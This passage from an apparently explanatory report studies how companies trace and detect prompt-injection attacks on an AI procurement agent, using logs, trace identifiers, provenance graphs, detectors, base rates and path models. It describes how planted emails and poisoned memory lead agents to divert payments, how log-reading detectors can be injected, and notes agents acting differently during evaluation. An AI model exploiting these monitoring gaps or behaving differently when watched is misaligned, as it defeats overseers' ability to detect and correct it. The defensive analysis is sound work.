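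The rule would miss the disputed-invoice path, where no bank details change. A graph is more general. Its arrows connect events that actually happened, and the company can search it the same way as the map made before deployment.

### What breaks the links

Shared service accounts are a common problem. If five agents use svc-procure, the repository log doesn't show which of them edited the record. A company might try to infer the agent from the application registered with its login system, but McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that this fails when several agents share one registration.

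If a log lacks a shared identifier, the analyst has to match entries by time. An agent that reads 60 messages an hour will have read about ten in any ten-minute window, and any of them could have led to the edit. Clock differences can also hide a real match. If the repository's clock is three minutes slow, the edit appears to have happened at 09:01, a minute before the email arrived, and a rule that requires the email to come first will miss it. The company can synchronise the clocks or allow for some error, but a wider margin also matches more unrelated messages.

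Memory breaks the links between events in a different way. The payment on day 18 happens in a new run, so a search for R-17 finds nothing after the edit. Only the supplier record connects the two runs, and a rule that looks back 24 hours from the payment would miss the edit. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) notes that a database row, a shared file or a scheduled job can carry an attack between sessions, often with no record of which prompt produced it. In its example, one session reads a secret value from a configuration file, a later session summarises it in a weekly digest, and another sends it out as an attachment to a status update, with nothing marking the attachment as secret.

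Some steps happen where the company has no logs. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that tools may operate outside an agent's monitoring boundary. If an outside provider makes the manufacturer's payments, the manufacturer can log the requests it sends and the replies it receives, but it needs the provider's cooperation to learn what happened in between.

### Trace identifiers

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. A trace covers one piece of work, such as an agent's run, and each timed operation within it is a span. A span records the IDs of its trace and of the span that started it, so an analyst can reconstruct which step led to which without comparing timestamps.

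OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for these records. The operation `invoke_agent` marks the start of an agent's work, and `execute_tool` marks a tool call. Other fields identify the agent, the conversation and the data source. With these names, one rule can work on agents from several vendors.

However, the conventions require the agent and conversation identifiers only when they are available or applicable, so a compliant product can still omit the field an analyst needs. Message text is also optional. By default, an investigator may learn that the agent read a message and then called a tool, but not what the message said. Recording the text would help, but would also put private correspondence in the logs.

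The conventions still had the status "Development" in April 2026, and the field names they define can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a detection rule looking for the old name would stop matching after an upgrade. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows.

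A complete agent trace is still only one of the four logs. It can be linked to the repository by trace identifier only if the agent's software sends the identifier with each edit and the repository stores it. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save space. If the manufacturer keeps a random tenth, it has a 10 per cent chance of having the run that edited the record and a 1 per cent chance of having both that run and the run that approved the payment.

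*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that splitting the logs by agent also hides sequences that involve more than one agent. It cautions, however, that an intruder in a central trace database would learn how the agents work together and which services they share. A company that joins its logs therefore has to protect the joined store more carefully than the separate logs.

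### Tokens that identify both user and agent

A delegated token can link log entries in place of the shared service account. OAuth is the usual standard for letting one application act for a user in another without the user's password. The application presents an access token, a signed set of facts that the receiving system checks. If the token identifies only the user, the user's actions and the agent's look the same in the log.

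Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, propose a token with separate fields for the user, the client application and the agent. In their example, the user is "user-456" and the agent is "actor-finance-v1". If the repository and the payment system both logged these fields, an analyst could find every action this agent took for this user in either system.

McGuinness's draft also covers chains of agents. Suppose a purchasing clerk gives a task to the procurement agent, which passes part of it to a payment agent. The token keeps the clerk as the subject, lists the payment agent as the current actor, and nests the procurement agent inside that entry as the previous actor. Two organisations might use the same agent name, so the draft identifies each actor by both its name and the issuer of that name.

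These are proposals, and companies can't yet assume that their suppliers support them. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* page lists Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft as no longer active, and McGuinness's expires on 1 November 2026 unless he renews it. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed another way to combine such extensions.

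Better tokens would make the entries easier to join, but they wouldn't reveal the attack, because a token records who delegated authority and has no field for whoever wrote the text the agent followed. On the procurement path, the token for the false edit would correctly identify the clerk and the agent, but the attacker appears only in the mail log.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records what caused what. Security researchers have long built these graphs from the activity of whole computers, with programs, files and network connections as nodes. According to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), many detectors learn what normal graphs look like and flag departures from them. On the procurement agent's computer, this activity would look the same during an attack as on any other day, because the agent's program contacts the mailbox, the repository and the payment system either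 way. Researchers have therefore added other sources. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes two earlier systems, OmegaLog and ALchemist, that combine system records with application logs.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph from an agent's run, with the user's prompt and the tool calls as nodes. An arrow runs from one call to another when a value from the first becomes an argument of the second. If the system can't trace a value to any node, it treats the source as hostile.

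The graph also gives each argument an "untrusted hop depth", the length of the longest unbroken chain of untrusted sources behind it. When the procurement agent copies an account number from an email into the supplier record, the number has a depth of 1. If the agent had instead copied the number from a page linked in the email, the depth would be 2, because both the page and the email that supplied its address are untrusted. A policy could forbid any change of bank details with a depth above 0.

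This would catch the edit on day 1 if the system recorded where the account number came from, but it would miss the payment on day 18. The agent's only action that day is to approve an invoice. The payment system takes the account number directly from the supplier record, so the number never appears among the agent's arguments and a graph of that run contains nothing hostile.

To connect the two runs, the manufacturer has to add arrows based on its other logs. The repository could give every edit a version number, and the payment system could log the version it used. The joined graph would then lead from M-81 to run R-17, to version 7 of S-204, and to the payment. This link is exact even if the two runs are 17 days apart.

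### Detection rates in tests

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a detector, *TraceAegis*, on an agent similar to the manufacturer's. Their agent handles purchase requests at a simulated car maker by finding the right department and submitting the request through the right channel. TraceAegis learns from normal runs which tools the agent uses, in what order, and under what conditions it takes each action. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a gateway can record, so a company could use it on a rented agent without seeing the agent's prompts.

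The dataset for this agent has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. With its most accurate model, TraceAegis detected 280 of the abnormal runs, or 93 per cent. It detected all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, but 130 of the 150 in which the sequence was familiar and the content was wrong. In one such case, a request for a service went to the equipment department. The same model without TraceAegis detected 13 of those 150 runs. The procurement attack resembles these harder cases because reading mail and then editing a record is a familiar sequence.

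Liu and colleagues don't state a false alarm rate, but their other figures imply about 18 false alarms in 300 normal runs, or 6 per cent. With a different model, TraceAegis raised about three false alarms but detected 86 per cent of the abnormal runs. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 altered sequences from an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, but Liu and colleagues give no false alarm figure for that result.

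Training a language model to judge traces worked much less well in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026). Del Rosario trained a small security model on 80,851 examples, after which it answered 74 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice security test correctly. He also tested it on 30 OpenTelemetry traces, half of them malicious. It labelled 9 of the 15 malicious traces and 10 of the 15 normal ones as malicious, and the rest as suspicious, so it cleared none. One false alarm was a run that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which the model classified as data theft. Del Rosario attributes the failure to his training data, about 90 per cent of which concerned attacks. Thirty traces are too few for a precise error rate, but they show that a good score on security questions doesn't guarantee useful alerts.

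Azarafrooz tested detectors on attacks spread across many sessions. One detector judged each session separately, and another gave a language model every incoming message in order. Both detectors' detection rates were about half as high on attacks reworded so that no single session looked suspicious as on attacks diluted by ordinary traffic. The second detector missed attacks even though the full log fitted easily within its model's input limit. A third detector, which kept only the 50 most telling fragments, was the only one whose detection rate held up on both sets of attacks. The comparison is preliminary because each set had only 54 scenarios and all the detectors used models from one family.

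A language model that reads logs can also be attacked through them, because outsiders choose some of the text in a log, such as file names and search terms (*Agentic Cloud Decoys*, 2026). Instructions planted in that text could make the model repeat the attacker's version of events or invent evidence. In Azarafrooz's benchmark, some messages are harmless in their own sessions but form an injection when a detector puts them together. It is safer to have ordinary code join the entries and apply the rules, and to use a model only to help an analyst understand the result.

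### Why most alerts are false

Half of the runs in the TraceAegis and Del Rosario tests were abnormal. In real use, attacks are a tiny fraction of runs, so even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose a software provider runs agents for many companies. Its agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and one of those runs is a real attack. A detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of normal runs. All these figures are illustrative. With D for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate, N for the number of runs and A for the number of attacks:

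Share of alerts that are real = (D × A) ÷ (D × A + F × (N − A))

= 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.009

About 1 alert in 100 is real. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each, checking a day's alerts takes about 17 hours. The 6 per cent false alarm rate implied for TraceAegis would produce about 6,000 false alerts a day, and only about 1 alert in 6,400 would be real.

Joining logs can supply a second signal. Suppose the provider raises an alert only when two detectors of the same quality both flag a run. If the detectors are independent, both will flag about 90 per cent of attacks (0.95 × 0.95) and one normal run in a million. The provider then gets one false alert every ten days, and about 9 in 10 alerts are real.

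Two signals are rarely that independent. If one detector flagged emails that mention new bank details and another flagged edits to bank details, both would raise a false alarm whenever a supplier really changed banks. The next table shows what happens as the second detector repeats more of the first one's false alarms. It assumes that the two detectors miss attacks independently, except in the last row, where they are identical.

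| Alert rule | Attacks detected | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Second repeats 1% of the first's false alarms | 90% | 1 | 47% |
| Second repeats 20% | 90% | 20 | 4% |
| Second repeats all of them | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. A better second signal, such as a bank's report that the name on the account doesn't match the supplier, would go wrong for a different reason.

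The provider can also examine fewer normal runs. Suppose only 200 of the 100,000 runs, including the attack, change a supplier's bank details. A detector that checks only those runs, with TraceAegis's detection rate and a 6 per cent false alarm rate, would raise about 12 false alerts a day, and about 1 alert in 14 would be real. The false alarm rate might well be higher for these runs, because genuine changes to bank details resemble the attack. Even so, a simple filter on the type of operation can help more than a much better detector.

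### What to log, and for how long

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents, and a readable record of which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. For the procurement path, the log of run R-17 should identify M-81 as the source of the new account number, because an entry with only "record updated" would not link the change to M-81.

The agencies also advise companies not to rely on an agent's account of its own work. They recommend that several independent monitors compare agents' reports with the system logs, that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. They illustrate the risk with a scenario in which an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover the whole file system.

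The agencies acknowledge that these measures produce large, repetitive logs, and they recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps the critical information. The manufacturer could delete routine status messages early, but it should keep the identifiers of messages, runs, records and payments for longer than its longest payment terms. If it pays suppliers after 60 days, a mail log kept for only 30 days will no longer contain M-81 when some payments go out.

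The agencies suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline for that agent. SANS and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave more specific advice in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that they recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Baselines for human users don't work for agents, because an agent's normal bursts of activity look abnormal to software calibrated for people.

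A 30-day baseline is a sensible minimum for frequent actions but may be too short for rare ones. If the manufacturer has 600 suppliers and each changes banks once every ten years, the baseline will contain about five genuine changes. It may also miss the end of a quarter, when invoices pile up. Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents keep running while the company collects the data. If an attack happens then, the baseline may include it as normal behaviour. A fixed rule, such as requiring a clerk's confirmation for new bank details, needs no baseline, so it can start on the first day.

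### Whether the alert comes in time

An alert prevents a loss only if someone acts on it before the operation finishes. Suppose logs reach the manufacturer's SIEM within 15 minutes, the joining software runs every hour, an analyst picks up an alert within four hours, and blocking a payment takes 15 minutes. The company then needs up to five and a half hours to stop an attack.

| Path | Time from hostile email to operation | Could the company stop it? |
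|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false account, invoice due on day 18 | 17 days | Yes, if the alert follows the edit |
| Payment to a false account, invoice due the same morning | Two hours | Probably not |
| Release of private data in the same run | Seconds | No |

The first answer depends on when the rule raises its alert. The rule described earlier alerts only after the agent approves an invoice on day 18, which may be only minutes before the money moves. Without the approval condition, the rule can alert on day 1, but it will also flag changes that a clerk has not yet had time to confirm by phone. Since the approval is 17 days away, the rule can allow two days for that call before alerting.

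Azarafrooz argues that joining logs is the wrong approach for agents, because by the time a SIEM query finds something, "the attack has already landed". He would inspect the incoming messages instead. The attacker's goal (G) shapes the message (M), the message shapes what the agent executes (E), and the execution produces the log (L). Information about the goal can be lost at each step but never gained, so:

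I(G; M) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

Here I(G; M) is the amount of information the message contains about the goal. The inequality is correct under his assumptions, and his point about timing is correct for a release of private data. But the inequality covers only what the attacker wants. Only the later records show whether the bank details changed and the money left. It is also easier to check whether an account number has changed than to work out what a sentence was meant to achieve. The procurement path is slow enough that the company has time to use both the message and the later records.

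SANS and AWS propose measuring delay in "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Because agents act in milliseconds, SANS and AWS recommend circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. False alarms limit how freely a company can use them. By the base-rate calculation above, automatic suspension based on the single detector would stop about 100 legitimate runs for every attack. Holding one payment until a clerk has checked it disrupts much less work, so a company can do it on weaker evidence.

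Their containment plan also includes revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outgoing traffic and disabling its tools. On the procurement path, none of these steps would correct the supplier record, so the money would still go to the attacker if a clerk or another agent approved the invoice on day 18. The company can follow the joined graph forward from M-81 to find and restore every record that the run changed.

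When private data can leave within seconds, an analyst cannot respond to an alert in time to stop it. The guidance from SANS and AWS therefore prioritizes checking each tool call before it runs and blocking anything the company has not explicitly allowed.

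## Why are these paths hard to model?

A company needs a path model to decide in advance which tool calls to block. This is a map, graph or list that predicts where outside text could lead an agent. Such models are hard to get right, and researchers have rarely compared the models' predictions with what attackers manage to do.

### Too many sequences to list

An agent with 30 tools that makes five calls can choose any tool each time, which allows 30⁵ = 24.3 million sequences. One more tool adds another 4.3 million. Each call also has arguments, so a single edit to a supplier record could involve any supplier and almost any account number.

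Checking each call on its own avoids this problem but misses harm that comes from combining calls. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites an experiment in which each prompt in an attack scored below 2 per cent for harmfulness, yet the full sequences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time across eight language models. These attacks were multi-turn conversations, so the success rate does not apply to a single planted email.

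Most sequences of tool calls are harmless or make no sense, so starting from the dangerous operations and working backwards is more efficient. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. It first finds tools that can do something risky with their input, such as running a command, and then looks for other tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a file, database record or cache. This produced 2,388 candidate chains, about 120 per application. By comparison, an application with 50 tools would allow more than 300 million sequences of five calls.

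Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing the tools one at a time would have missed them. However, the search finds only chains that end in an operation on its list of risky programming functions. The manufacturer would have to add ordinary business actions, such as approving an invoice, to that list. The program also tests attacks by the agent's own user, so outsiders may be unable to exploit some of the 365 vulnerabilities.

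Grouping tools by capability also shortens the search. If an agent's 30 tools fall into four groups, five calls allow only 4⁵ = 1,024 patterns. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, looking for those that take in outside content, read private data or send data out. It found 1,062 that could be used in an attack.

Like the lethal trifecta, these groups cover only data theft, so the manufacturer would need other groups for changing a record and paying money. Grouping also hides details, since a tool that edits a supplier's postal address and one that edits its bank details would both count as changing a record. The groups are therefore best for finding candidate paths. A reviewer can then examine the arguments on those paths only.

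### Steps linked by language

In a conventional attack graph, a software flaw or a configured connection usually links two steps. On the procurement path, the hostile email connects to the bank details only because the agent reads the email and writes the bank details. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent's software, the language model and every server are secure on their own, and that the attacker can't access the traffic between them. Their attack still works because text from one tool can influence the agent's request to the next, which a scan of each component for flaws would not detect.

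Such a link can cause harm even without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's medical appointment. The agent emails a colleague about the change and reveals what the appointment is for. Every tool worked as intended, and nobody had deliberately connected private appointments to outgoing mail.

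The cautious approach is to keep the taint search's assumption that every such link exists, then rule out some links with ordinary software. Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is and how much to trust its output. A program outside the language model could then use these labels to block private data from reaching a tool that writes to external destinations.

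Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the calendar agent, using software that checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a test on sample inputs, but it applies only to the simplified model, only up to that length, and only if the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues accept that the labels on tools from an open market would need further checking.

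### The same input, different actions

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may act differently on identical prompts because of randomness in the language model, differences in the rest of its input or changes in its surroundings. A single test in which the agent does no harm therefore doesn't show that a path is closed. If an agent follows a planted instruction in 2 per cent of runs, the chance that 50 independent tests all miss this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Testers would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, in which case even a long series of tests could give misleading results.

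Existing security frameworks help little with this problem, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, which scored 16 of them against 193 threats. The frameworks covered threats from unpredictable behaviour least of the nine categories, averaging 1.23 on a three-point scale. This is weak evidence, because generative AI produced the first list of threats and a small organisation did the scoring.

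Modeling what the agent's permissions allow is easier than predicting what it will do. Nobody can be sure whether the procurement agent will edit a record on a given day, but the company can look up whether its account is allowed to. A permission model also covers operations that an agent reaches by a route nobody listed, because the permissions limit what it can do by any route. The model can still miss a path if the inventory is incomplete.

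Listing paths by permissions produces some false paths, which the permissions allow but the agent would rarely or never take. The procurement agent needs its permissions to edit records and approve invoices, so its path stays on the list whether it obeys one hostile email in three or one in a million. To tell these cases apart, the company has to simulate attacks or hire red-teamers. The agencies caution that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture real conditions only in part. It is therefore better to identify paths from permissions and then use tests to judge how urgent they are.

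### Changes after the assessment

The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation connects a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on its stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. A path model made at start-up would go out of date just as those stored decisions do.

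Even a small improvement to an agent can open an attack path. Suppose the manufacturer gives the procurement agent a tool for answering suppliers' emails. The agent can now read hostile mail, read confidential prices and send messages out, which completes Willison's lethal trifecta. This creates a new path for leaking private data, although it makes the bank details no easier to change.

If the company keeps its inventory machine-readable, it can rerun the taint search after every change and review only the new paths. Attack tests take more work, so it might repeat them only when it replaces the language model or when a new path ends in a consequential operation. The agencies also recommend expanding agents' access in stages, and the company could reassess at each stage. Keeping an assessment current is harder when an agent loads new code or creates other agents while it runs. The company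 could forbid this, or limit anything the agent creates to the access the agent already has.

### Memory separates cause from effect

A model that includes every store the agent writes to, as the taint search does, can connect the hostile email to a payment in a later run. It is harder to model how long the false entry lasts. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) states that attack graph tools such as MulVAL assume attackers never lose anything they have gained. This assumption simplifies the search, but a model that uses it keeps the false account number in the record forever. In practice, a clerk might correct the number on day 10, before the invoice falls due.

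That error is on the safe side, but it would be risky to assume that correcting the record ends the attack. If the agent also copied the false account number into its notes, a later session could put it back in the record. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists cleaning up poisoned memory as an open research direction. For now, the company can trace the run's changes as it would after an alert, and check the notes as well as the record.

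### Systems that belong to others

The manufacturer can't inspect its payment provider's software, and it may not hear when the provider changes it. Even with the code, a reviewer can miss many problems. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Code analysis flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, while running the servers in a sandbox flagged all nine. The test was very small, and the misses may reflect a gap in one analyser, but the results support running a component as well as reading its code.

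A company usually can't run a provider's payment system in a sandbox, so it has to assume that the provider could return hostile text and pass on any data it receives. These assumptions add more false paths to the model. A contract that requires notice of changes and access to logs would remove some of these paths and help repair the broken log links that hinder detection.

### Which kinds of path have solid evidence?

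*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of systems in which several agents interact. Its definition covers the procurement example only in the version split into two agents. It divides the works into 115 that had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations and 82 that point to newer questions. The table shows how many of the 115 it cites as representative of each kind of attack path. Some works appear in more than one row.

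| Kind of path | Representative works |
|---|---|
| Inputs that look harmless separately do harm together | 10 |
| Hostile influence spreads or persists | 11 |
| An attacker changes how messages travel or which roles agents have | 7 |
| Agents secretly coordinate or mislead a group | 13 |
| Other agents or stored data steer an agent away from its goal | Sparse; 4 related works |
| Private information leaks between agents | 11 |
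| Delegation lets authority spread beyond its purpose | 10 |
| One agent disrupts shared resources or controls | Sparse; 1 direct work |

The path through the split procurement agent combines persistence, because the false account number stays in the record, with delegation, because the payment agent trusts that record. Solid evidence supports both. Yang and colleagues describe how such risks could form a longer chain, but they assembled it from several papers and don't claim that any single study demonstrates it. There is much less evidence for a slower attack, in which false notes gradually change how the payment agent treats a supplier.

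They also warn against inferring an attack's consequence from its name. A prompt injection may stop at the first agent, spread to others, persist in memory or reach a privileged tool. Linking "prompt injection" directly to "stolen payment" in a path model assumes the result the model was meant to establish. Yang and colleagues ask evaluators to state what they want to protect and to verify the harm. In a test of the procurement agent, that means checking whether money arrived in the wrong account, not just whether the agent agreed to change the account.

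A path can also stay open after one step is blocked. If the manufacturer filters the text of emails but not of invoices, instructions planted in an invoice can still reach the agent.

Two of the difficulties above have hardly been tested: attack paths can appear when the set of agents changes, and when several organisations run the agents. Of the 44 evaluations in the review, 42 kept the same agents throughout. The other two let agents create further agents, but only to a limited extent and under one administrator.

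### Starting from the loss

The Five Eyes agencies reason that security risks in agents often come from interactions between components, which an analysis of one component at a time can miss. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The analyst draws the system as controllers that act on processes and receive feedback from them (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). The analyst then identifies losses, hazards, unsafe control actions, and constraints that prevent those actions, in that order (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026).

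For the manufacturer, the loss is money paid to someone it doesn't owe. The hazard is a payment system that is ready to send money to an account the supplier doesn't own. The agent's control action is to approve an invoice. STPA considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe, with these illustrative results:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent never approves a valid invoice, and the supplier stops delivering. |
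| Given when it should not be | The agent approves an invoice while the supplier's new bank details are unconfirmed. |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent approves the invoice first, and the clerk telephones the supplier afterwards. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent ends a hold on payments before the supplier confirms receipt of the first one. |

The analyst then looks for causes of each unsafe action. The agent might approve an invoice with unconfirmed bank details because of planted instructions, a clerk's mistyped number, or its own misreading of a genuine email. In every case, the agent has no reliable feedback on who owns the account. The payment system must therefore refuse any account that nobody has independently confirmed with the supplier. This constraint works for any wording of the email and any sequence of tools, so the analyst doesn't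 have to list 24.3 million possibilities.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents by turning such constraints into four kinds of rules. For the manufacturer, the rules could block payments to unconfirmed accounts, require a phone call after each change of bank, allow routine payments to confirmed accounts, and have a person decide unclear cases. Software outside the agent would enforce the rules.

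STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so it can't show which of two unsafe actions will happen more often. It also depends on the analyst's drawing of the system. If the analyst leaves out another factory that can edit the supplier records, the analysis will miss errors that start there. The work is laborious, and using a language model to speed it up creates another system to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* points out that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the result. The agencies give reasons for using STPA on agents but no test results. STPA is a sensible way to choose hard limits for a few consequential operations, but a company with many lesser paths would still need a map of them.

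### Has anyone validated a path model?

To validate a path model, researchers have to record its predictions and compare them with what independent testers achieve. Sommestad and Sandström did this for MulVAL, the tool that ATAG extends. They built computer networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines, and gave MulVAL the network settings and vulnerability scan results. MulVAL produced 495,360 attack paths. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked the networks for 48 hours and took full control of 40 machines.

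| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Machines | Machines the teams took over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had classed as impossible to take over. The scanner had missed the flaws the teams used on all 34 of those machines. Adding the missing flaws corrected only seven of the predictions, because MulVAL also underestimated how much control an attacker would gain from them.

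The test was limited because the machines were unusually out of date and a team's failure in two days doesn't prove that an attack was impossible. The failures are therefore weak evidence that MulVAL was wrong about the 74 machines it classed as possible to take over but the teams didn't. The 34 successes on supposedly safe machines are much stronger evidence that it made errors.

Sommestad and Sandström see little reason to doubt MulVAL's logic when its input is correct. Incomplete input could be a worse problem for agents, because no scanner can list the sentences that will steer a language model. When they cautiously counted any level of access as a positive prediction and added the missing flaws to the input, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes, but it also predicted success on most of the machines that the teams had failed to take over.

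The evidence for agent path models is thinner. Wu and colleagues checked a sample of their predicted chains by hand and found 91.5 per cent correct. This measures how many predictions were false, but not how many real chains the program missed. The AgentLens test on recorded flaws in OpenClaw partly checks the method against other people's findings, but the ATAG test doesn't. No published study appears to have compared an agent path model with the results of independent testers who hadn't seen its predictions. The rankings are even less certain, since a method can find the right paths and still put them in the wrong order.

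### A study that would settle it

A better study could follow the Swedish design with some changes:

1. Several companies supply copies of their agents, with invented data and payment systems that move no money.
2. Analysts use taint maps, attack graphs and STPA to predict which consequential operations an outsider can reach, and by which paths. Where a method allows it, they also rank the paths and give each a probability. An experienced reviewer with one day and no special tools makes a separate list for comparison.
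3. Two independent teams attack the agents without seeing the predictions. They have only an outsider's access, and they work for several weeks so that attacks through memory have time to finish.
4. A third team tries the predicted paths that the others ignored, and a random sample of operations that the analysts called unreachable. The Swedish study had no such step.
5. The organisers replace a language model or add a tool, then repeat part of the test to see how quickly the predictions go out of date.

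The teams should record each successful attack as a chain of events from the first hostile text to the verified harm. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping such records and replaying the attack with parts changed or removed to test whether the claimed chain caused the harm. Of the 20 evaluations in their review that used full execution traces, only one recorded an explicit graph of how events depended on each other.

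The study would mainly report what share of the successful attack paths each method had predicted and how many of its predicted paths were false. The organisers could also test how well each method ranked the paths. If 12 of 80 predicted paths worked, ten chosen at random would include 1.5 working ones on average, so a useful ranking should have clearly more than that in its top ten. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, attempts on paths rated at 20 per cent should succeed about a fifth of the time. The study couldn't show how often real attackers try these paths, and data on that is scarce.

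The study would have to be fairly large. If the teams found ten working paths and a method had predicted nine of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 56 to nearly 100 per cent. With 36 out of 40, the interval would narrow to between 76 and 97 per cent. A single agent may not have 40 distinct working paths, so several companies would need to take part. A company would have little reason to pay for a method that predicted no more of the successful paths than the reviewer did in one day and listed as many false ones.
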